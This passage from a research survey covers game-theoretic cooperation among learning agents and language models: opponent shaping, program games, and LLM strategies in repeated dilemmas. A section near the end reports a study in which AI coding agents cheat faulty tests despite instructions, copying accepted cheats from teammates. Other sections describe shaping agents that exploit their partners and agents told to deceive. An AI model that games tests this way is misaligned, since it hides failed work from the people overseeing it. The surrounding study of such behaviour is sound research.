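where $\pi^B_\lambda$ is Bob's strategy in universe $\lambda$ and $w$ is the probability Ann gives that universe, counting her own move as evidence.

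Suppose that before a single Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann assigns a probability of 0.4 each to the universes where both players cooperate and where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two where their moves differ. If she cooperates, the universes where she defects are ruled out, so the probability that Bob cooperates is 0.4/0.5, or 80 per cent, and her expected payoff is 2.4. If she defects, Bob has an 80 per cent chance of defecting too, and her expected payoff is 1.8. She therefore cooperates. An ordinary agent would put Bob's chance of cooperating at 50 per cent whatever it did, and would defect because it would expect 3 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating. In general, Ann should cooperate if she thinks the probability that Bob's move will match hers is above 5/7.

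Ann's choice is evidence about what kind of universe she is in, for example one where Bob runs the same program, but it does not cause Bob's choice in any of these universes. Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence in this way. Its main rival, causal decision theory, recommends defection because Ann's choice cannot change Bob's. Rapoport's 1966 argument that two rational players in the same position must decide alike leads to the same conclusion as evidential decision theory.

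For Ann's predictions to become accurate, her hypotheses must include the true universe, a condition known as a grain of truth. The regress returns here, because if Bob's strategy is missing from her list, adding it changes her best reply. Bob's list may lack that new reply, and adding it changes his best reply too. Meulemans and colleagues proved that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents who use the same predictor. They call it the Reflective Universal Inductor. It is a fixed point of this process, so it contains every layer at once. But like the reflective oracles it is meant to replace, it is an idealised standard that no practical system could run.

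They also proved that a preference for simple hypotheses makes such an agent expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so the agent gives it a higher prior probability.

The framework has its own equilibrium concept, the subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's strategy must be the best reply to its beliefs, including those about how similar the others are, and these beliefs must agree with what happens in play. Meulemans and colleagues proved that agents with a grain of truth in repeated games come close to such an equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents must also take their true similarities into account, and reaching one requires further conditions.

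The subjective concept allows both good and bad outcomes, because agents never test their beliefs about moves that nobody makes. Ann may cooperate forever because she believes Bob would defect whenever she did. Bob might be a program that always cooperates, and she would never discover that she could have had 5 by defecting. Two agents may also defect forever because each believes the other would exploit its cooperation.

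Self-prediction changes the outcome only through these beliefs about similarity. Meulemans and colleagues showed that an agent that treats its own strategy and its surroundings as unrelated behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such agents, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, approach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Predictive policy improvement is a practical approximation of this framework. Weis and colleagues proved that if their agents converge and predict play perfectly, their play is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. The proof allows an agent to believe that any untried move would bring the lowest possible payoff, so the proof does not favour cooperation. They attribute the cooperation in their experiments to mutual extortion, so it remains unclear whether reasoning about similarity would produce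 cooperation in practice.

### A learned rule for learning

Lee and colleagues separated the two time scales again. Their method, DUOS, uses one network to play and another to decide how the first should learn:

- **Inner level:** a small network holds the current strategy, which consists of five probabilities of cooperating. It changes after every match of 20 rounds.
- **Outer level:** a second network is the update rule. It reads the moves and payoffs of the agent's own matches and determines how far each probability should move. The largest step would take a probability from 0.5 to 0.73.

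Training adjusts the update rule to raise the agent's payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches. After training, the rule stays fixed, and the agent starts each lifetime with a random strategy. The agent never has access to its opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning method.

The training partners were copies of DUOS in 40 per cent of lifetimes and naive learners in another 40 per cent. They were agents that nearly always cooperated in 10 per cent and agents that nearly always defected in the remaining 10 per cent. Lee and colleagues then ran six rounds modelled on Policy Space Response Oracles, in which they trained new opponents to exploit the current rule and added them to the training partners.

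In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both started by cooperating about half the time. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. Over the lifetime, DUOS averaged a payoff of 3.96 and the naive learner 0.90, which is less than the 1 it could have guaranteed.

To check whether DUOS was steering the learner, Lee and colleagues replayed these lifetimes with DUOS using its final strategy from the first match. The naive learner then ended up cooperating in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. DUOS's success therefore depends on how its strategy changes over time.

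Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8 per cent of their final rounds, and pairs from separate training runs behaved similarly. The training method makes this less surprising, because when copies trained against each other, Lee and colleagues scored each one by the average of both payoffs. This scoring makes sense for a developer who expects every copy to follow the same rule, but it gives the copies a shared goal in that part of the training.

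In a tournament of five games, DUOS ranked first overall among the four methods that entered all of them. Its results in the separate games were mixed:

| Game | Entrants | DUOS's rank | DUOS's average | Best average among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.96 |
| Matching pennies | 7 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Chicken | 7 | 3 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Stag hunt | 7 | 5 | 3.42 | 3.67 |
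| Coin Game | 5 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

DUOS won the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on total points, partly by exploiting the naive learner, even though six of its eight opponents outscored it head to head. Without the naive learner in the tournament, DUOS would still have come first, but with an average of 1.93, far below the 3 for mutual cooperation.

We can also treat the Prisoner's Dilemma results as a deployment game in which two developers each choose one of the nine entrants. Against DUOS, another copy of DUOS averages 2.93, and the next best entrant, a version of LOLA that infers its opponent's strategy from play, averages 2.76. So if both developers chose DUOS, neither would gain by switching to another entrant. A new candidate could make switching worthwhile. In a separate test, an exploiter trained against DUOS earned 0.08 more than tit-for-tat would have.

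In Chicken, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma. M-FOS and SHAPER, another shaping method, drove straight, and so did DUOS most of the time. A crash scores 0 and giving way scores 1, and DUOS averaged 0.11 against M-FOS and 0.07 against SHAPER. A version trained on Chicken gave way and averaged 0.98 against M-FOS. This was better for DUOS, but it also rewarded M-FOS for driving straight. Learning from varied partners had not removed the commitment race, since M-FOS's average in a tournament without SHAPER rose from 1.60 to 2.31 when the version trained on Chicken took part.

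DUOS did not learn to shape its opponents in the Coin Game. The game has too many situations for the update rule to adjust to each one separately, so the rule could only keep an ordinary learning step at full size, shrink it or reverse it. It learned to leave the step almost unchanged, which made DUOS an ordinary learner.

### A simulated investment market

Opponent shaping has also reached a larger economic model. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, used InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies decide how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change, and investors decide which companies to fund. The chance of each kind of harmful climate event in year $t$ is

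$$P_t = \frac{\mu t}{1+\lambda U_t} + P_0,$$

where $U_t$ is the total spent so far, $\lambda$ is how effective the spending is, and $\mu$ and $P_0$ are constants.

Duque and colleagues found that the original simulation was not much of a dilemma, since even investors who cared almost only about the climate did not change the outcome. Companies face a dilemma only when climate spending is effective enough to benefit them all if they all spend, but not effective enough to benefit a company that spends alone. To create one, Duque and colleagues made spending 70 times as effective as in the original. The original's designers had calibrated its effectiveness to estimates of the real cost of limiting warming, so the new results describe an altered economy.

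They trained the agents with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method. An agent's advantage $A_i(t)$ is how much better its prospects are after the moves at time $t$ than it expected. The method replaces this with

$$A_i(t) + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_i(k)\Big)\sum_{j\ne i}A_j(t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. If things have recently gone better than expected for an agent, it learns to favour moves that also help the others. If they have gone worse, it learns to favour moves that hurt them. This resembles tit-for-tat.

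These agents produced more total wealth than agents trained by a standard method, even when the standard agents got extra rewards for climate-friendly investment. They also spent the least on the climate while reaching the lowest climate risk possible in the simulation. Training agents to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards failed to find the best outcome with more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment kept working with up to ten agents.

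It is unclear how much of this success comes from resolving a dilemma. Companies that free-ride would be expected to spend too little, but the selfish agents spent more than the Advantage Alignment agents. The improvement came from spending at the right times and sharing the cost. Duque and colleagues explain that the method also favours cooperation early in training. The agents' expectations lag behind their improving play, so results keep exceeding them, and the formula gives extra weight to other agents' gains. Finally, all the companies shared one network and all the investors another, which rival firms would not do.

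### From small games to deployed systems

Weis and colleagues suggest that cooperation could emerge in much larger models in the same way, because these models already adapt in context and train on varied material. Their experiments support the mechanism in one game with two actions. They tested training with half the games against random strategies and training with none, so the results do not show how small that share could be and still produce cooperation, or whether the varied behaviour in a language model's training data would have the same effect. Labels that identify the partner may matter more, because commercial agents will often know which company's agent they are dealing with, and in the experiments that kind of knowledge led to defection.

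The mechanism also needs slow learning on both sides. A deployed model can adapt within a conversation, but its weights usually stay fixed until the next release. Until then it is like the frozen agent in the second staged test, and anyone who can practise against it may learn to extort it. Its developer could train the next version against the extortioner, but this would lead to cooperation only if the extortioner also kept learning.

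## What language models do when a game has several levels, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can test a language model on a game by describing the game, showing it the moves so far and asking for the next one. Unlike the small networks in the shaping experiments, a language model has been trained on text about tit-for-tat and the Prisoner's Dilemma. A sensible move may therefore come from memory or the wording of the prompt rather than from reasoning about the other player.

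### Repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each, with many different payoff tables. GPT-4 did best, earning 85 per cent of what it could have earned if both sides had played to its advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if its partner defected in round one and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Rewording the prompt made little difference, but GPT-4 did resume cooperating when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

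Several newer models are more forgiving. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They used the common payoffs and called the actions L and R. After defecting against a cooperator, Claude Sonnet 4 returned to cooperation in all 50 trials, Llama 3.3 in 49, GPT-5 in 27, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1 and GPT-4o in none. GPT-4 was in the same position after it retaliated against the partner that defected only once. These answers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama would return to cooperation after one round of retaliation and GPT-5 usually within a few, while Gemini and GPT-4o would keep defecting.

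GPT-4 also played the last round like any other. When Pal and colleagues told their five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, four cooperated to the end and lost points by doing so. GPT-5 defected in round ten of every game and never earlier, like the last-round defector in the deployment game. No model extended backward induction to earlier rounds, although GPT-5 would have scored higher against another GPT-5 by defecting in round nine.

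Claude Sonnet 4 hardly responded to the expected length of the game. Its strategy, which Pal and colleagues call Forgiver, defects only after the other player has defected against its cooperation. A player who always defects against Forgiver earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which is better than steady cooperation whenever the game might end. If each round has a 50 per cent chance of being the last, this player can expect 7.33 points, compared with 6 for steady cooperation. Claude kept the same strategy even then, while Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative, as theory predicts. Forgiver still came first in 12 of 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies, because those strategies seldom defect first and so rarely exploited it.

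### Predicting a move and acting on the prediction

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is best whatever a model forecasts the other player will do, so the game cannot test whether the model uses its forecasts. Akata and colleagues' other main game, the Battle of the Sexes, makes this testable because the best choice depends on what the other player chooses. Two players each choose football or ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

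GPT-4 played this game against a program that alternated between the two events, as people often do. It chose its own favourite every time, which matched the program in half the rounds and averaged 5 points. Following the pattern would have averaged 8.5. When the researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted correctly from round five onwards, or from round three if it was only watching the game, but it still did not act on its predictions when it played.

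GPT-4 started alternating when prompted to predict the other player's move and reason from that prediction before choosing its own. Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play against GPT-4 with or without this prompt. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated with the prompted version more often and scored higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly with the prompt, but people's scores did not change significantly.

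Asking a model for a prediction adds one step of reasoning, but it is harder to show that a model takes several. Tewolde and colleagues included a small version of the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price gets that amount plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. Naming $4 is never worse than naming $5. Once $5 is ruled out, naming $3 is never worse than naming $4, and once $4 is ruled out, naming $2 is never worse than naming $3. Newer models nearly always made the uncooperative choice, as if they had followed all three steps.

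However, a player needs only one step of reasoning to choose $2. Against an opponent who names a price at random, naming $2 earns $3.50 on average, $3 earns $3.25, $4 earns $2.75 and $5 earns $2. A player who assumes a random opponent therefore makes the same choice as one who reasons without limit. The guessing game measures depth of reasoning better because each further step leads to a different number.

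### Strategies that models write for each other to read

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models understand strategies written as code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. It was still right 84.2 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising names such as "tit-for-tat". Some other models relied on names much more. The same changes reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 Coder, used without step-by-step reasoning, from 68.5 to 49.8 per cent.

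This still falls short of what a program equilibrium requires. Every question is about the same unconditional cooperator, so a model never has to work out how a program would respond to one the model might write itself.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing. The agents then saw each other's programs and the results, and wrote new ones, ten times in all. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

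The programs read their opponents' code most in the first of these ten games and much less afterwards. They also became simpler, and the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat that respond only to past moves, so they were largely playing an ordinary repeated game. The base game already had ten rounds, which allowed a program to sustain cooperation without reading its opponent's code. In the Coin Game, where no such simple rule was available, the programs grew more complex.

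In a simulation where the more successful kinds of agent spread, the non-deceptive and the deceptive agents could each take over the Prisoner's Dilemma population and keep it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria. But the simulation compares only three sets of instructions, as in a deployment game, and does not show whether some other program could exploit the survivors. A later work, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), studies mutual transparency in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another.

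### Training one language model to shape another

Opponent shaping needs a partner that learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Marta Emili Garcia Segura, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi used two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. M-FOS has a separate network that chooses the playing agent's strategy. The new method, ShapeLLM, has a single model and puts what it needs to remember in the prompt:

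1. The two models play 20 rounds. In each round they see the payoffs and the last pair of moves, and answer with one letter.
2. The partner, a naive learner, updates its weights to raise its own score.
3. They play four more episodes like this, and the partner updates after each one. The shaper's prompt also includes a running count of every outcome so far, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3".
4. After the fifth episode, the shaper updates its weights to raise its total score over all 100 rounds.

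The table compares pairs of naive learners with pairs in which one model is a shaper. The numbers are average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

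The highest possible payoff in this Prisoner's Dilemma is 4, which a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates, and the shaper got almost that much. It did well whether the partner at first cooperated about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, though it had to encourage less cooperative partners for longer before it could exploit them. Presenting the payoffs as a table reduced the shaper's average to 3.50, which is still more than mutual cooperation yields.

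This is harsher than extortion, which has to leave the partner better off for cooperating. Here the partner kept cooperating for 0.10 per round when it could have guaranteed itself 1 by defecting, probably because it defected so rarely that it had little chance to learn that defecting would score higher. Garcia Segura and colleagues had a similar problem when a reworded prompt made both models cooperate almost every time from the start. Some pairs kept doing so until the researchers added a reward for trying both actions.

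A control experiment tested whether the extra information in the shaper's prompt was enough to explain its success. It was not, since a naive learner given a count of outcomes from the current episode still ended up in mutual defection. But that learner kept the ordinary training settings, whereas the shaper in the main Prisoner's Dilemma experiment had a tenth of its partner's learning rate and updated a fifth as often. The control therefore does not show how much of the shaper's advantage came from tracking its partner across episodes and how much came from changing more slowly than its partner.

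The last two rows of the table show shaping that helps the partner. In the stag hunt, 90 per cent of naive pairs settled on the worse equilibrium, while pairs with a shaper consistently reached the better one. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper got 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, which gave it a reason to steer its partner towards cooperating. With the ordinary payoffs, it lacked that reason and exploited its partner.

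Neither model wrote down any reasoning, so the shaper may not explicitly represent its partner's learning. Unlike most deployed models, the partner updated its weights every 20 rounds, so the experiment applies most directly to systems that keep training on their own interactions.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues also used their six models and four dilemmas to compare four ways to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total, with instructions to maximise their own points. Repetition and reputation rely on future rounds. The other two arrangements work within a single round, and we can see how with the common payoffs:

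- **A mediator** plays for anyone who delegates to it. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects on that player's behalf. This works like CliqueBot, with delegation in place of identical code.
- **A contract** moves payoffs between the players. If a lone defector has to pay the other player 3, defecting alone yields 2 and cooperating alone yields 3, so cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does.

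The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which proposal to use. The following table shows payoffs averaged over the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
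|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation, so the large differences reflect how the models use them. Contracts left the models the least to work out, because one good proposal could make cooperation the obvious choice. But the experimenters enforced contracts and mediators' decisions at no cost. Repetition needs no enforcement, so its score of 0.99 after switching is more impressive. Switching changed only which models were playing, and no model learned anything.

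The reputation results suggest that the models were not working out the value of future cooperation. Players who can see the records of past partners can tell justified punishment from exploitation, but the models did no better with this information. Their lower score may be due to chance, as the margins of error overlap. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Reputation worked better when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what theory predicts.

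*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that reasoning models cooperate less than others, but in Tewolde and colleagues' tests without any arrangement, newer models without reasoning defected too. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated in a single round, doing so about half the time in most of the dilemmas. It sometimes recognised the best action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation was not a sign of greater insight.

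### Memory, wording and imitation

A model may simply recall a well-known strategy. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 kept using Forgiver however long the game was likely to last, and even when Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperation until cooperation no longer brought any joint gain. GPT-5 is harder to explain this way because it used Forgiver at low costs, cooperated less as the cost rose, and almost always defected at the highest costs.

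Models may also reproduce the way people play. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025) presents evidence of this, but warns of a "Clever Hans" effect in research that treats models as stand-ins for human minds. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from people nearby.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the payoffs. In *Strategic behavior of large language models*, GPT-4 cooperated in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between friends. Its stated reason was that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship, although the lack of later rounds is usually a reason to defect. Pal and colleagues added single sentences to their prompt. "Try to get more points than the other agent" made four of the five models defect constantly, which is reasonable because it changes their goal. "Maximize your own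 number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, even though the game was repeated and the prompt already described the reward as total points.

Agents can influence each other even when there is no game between them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents worked on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and the instructions forbade cheating. Each agent had its own copy of the task, and its teammates' choices did not affect whether its code passed, so it had no strategic reason to predict or influence them.

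Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which nothing was marked as accepted. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of agents without one.

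By changing one feature at a time, Vaid could separate several causes:

- **Permission:** a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they had seen no cheat. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.
- **A working method:** an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.
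- **Another agent's example:** all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat that appeared to be a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. Most of the copying therefore did not depend on a teammate.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the effect does not appear in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

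Copying of this kind can look like strategy. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma copies whichever move earned more in the last round. After mutual cooperation it cooperates, because that is the only move it saw. After any other outcome it defects, because defection either earned the higher payoff, 5, or was the only move played. This is grim trigger, and GPT-4o's answers to Pal and colleagues matched it in every case. An agent can therefore appear to punish defectors without considering that punishment might change their behaviour.

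### Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

One way to test whether a model is only copying is to change the payoffs while keeping the history the same. Raising the cost of cooperation in Pal and colleagues' game does not change which move earned more in the last round, so an agent that only copies success would not react. GPT-5 did react, which rules out this explanation for its answers. Another test is to choose a partner against whom copying fails. In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who repeats the alternating program's last move will never match its current one.

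When models write programs to play for them, the base game should have only one round, so that tit-for-tat has no history to use. Researchers could then give a model two opponents' programs that look almost identical but behave differently, and two that look different but behave the same. If the model understands the code, the program it writes should respond to how the opponents' programs behave rather than how they look.

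Lee and colleagues' replay test freezes one agent's strategy at an early stage. In studies of shaping, this would help to distinguish an agent that steers another from one that only learns slowly. Running the same test on ShapeLLM, along with a control that learns as slowly as the shaper but remembers nothing from earlier episodes, would show what the shaper's memory contributes.

Beliefs about beliefs need a test in which nothing else changes. The penalty example from the hypergame section could provide one. A model always sees the stag hunt, where defecting alone pays 2, and receives one of three messages about its partner:

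1. The partner sees the same game and knows that the model does too.
2. The partner sees a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting alone pays 5.
3. The partner sees the stag hunt but thinks the model sees a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Cooperation is reasonable after the first message, but the model should defect after the other two. The researchers should also ask it to predict its partner's move, since GPT-4 could predict correctly without acting on its prediction. A model relying on its memory of the stag hunt would make the same move in all three cases, and it has no earlier moves to copy. The first case is also a necessary baseline. GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the better equilibrium in Tewolde and colleagues' ordinary stag hunt, so its defection after the third message would reveal little on its own.
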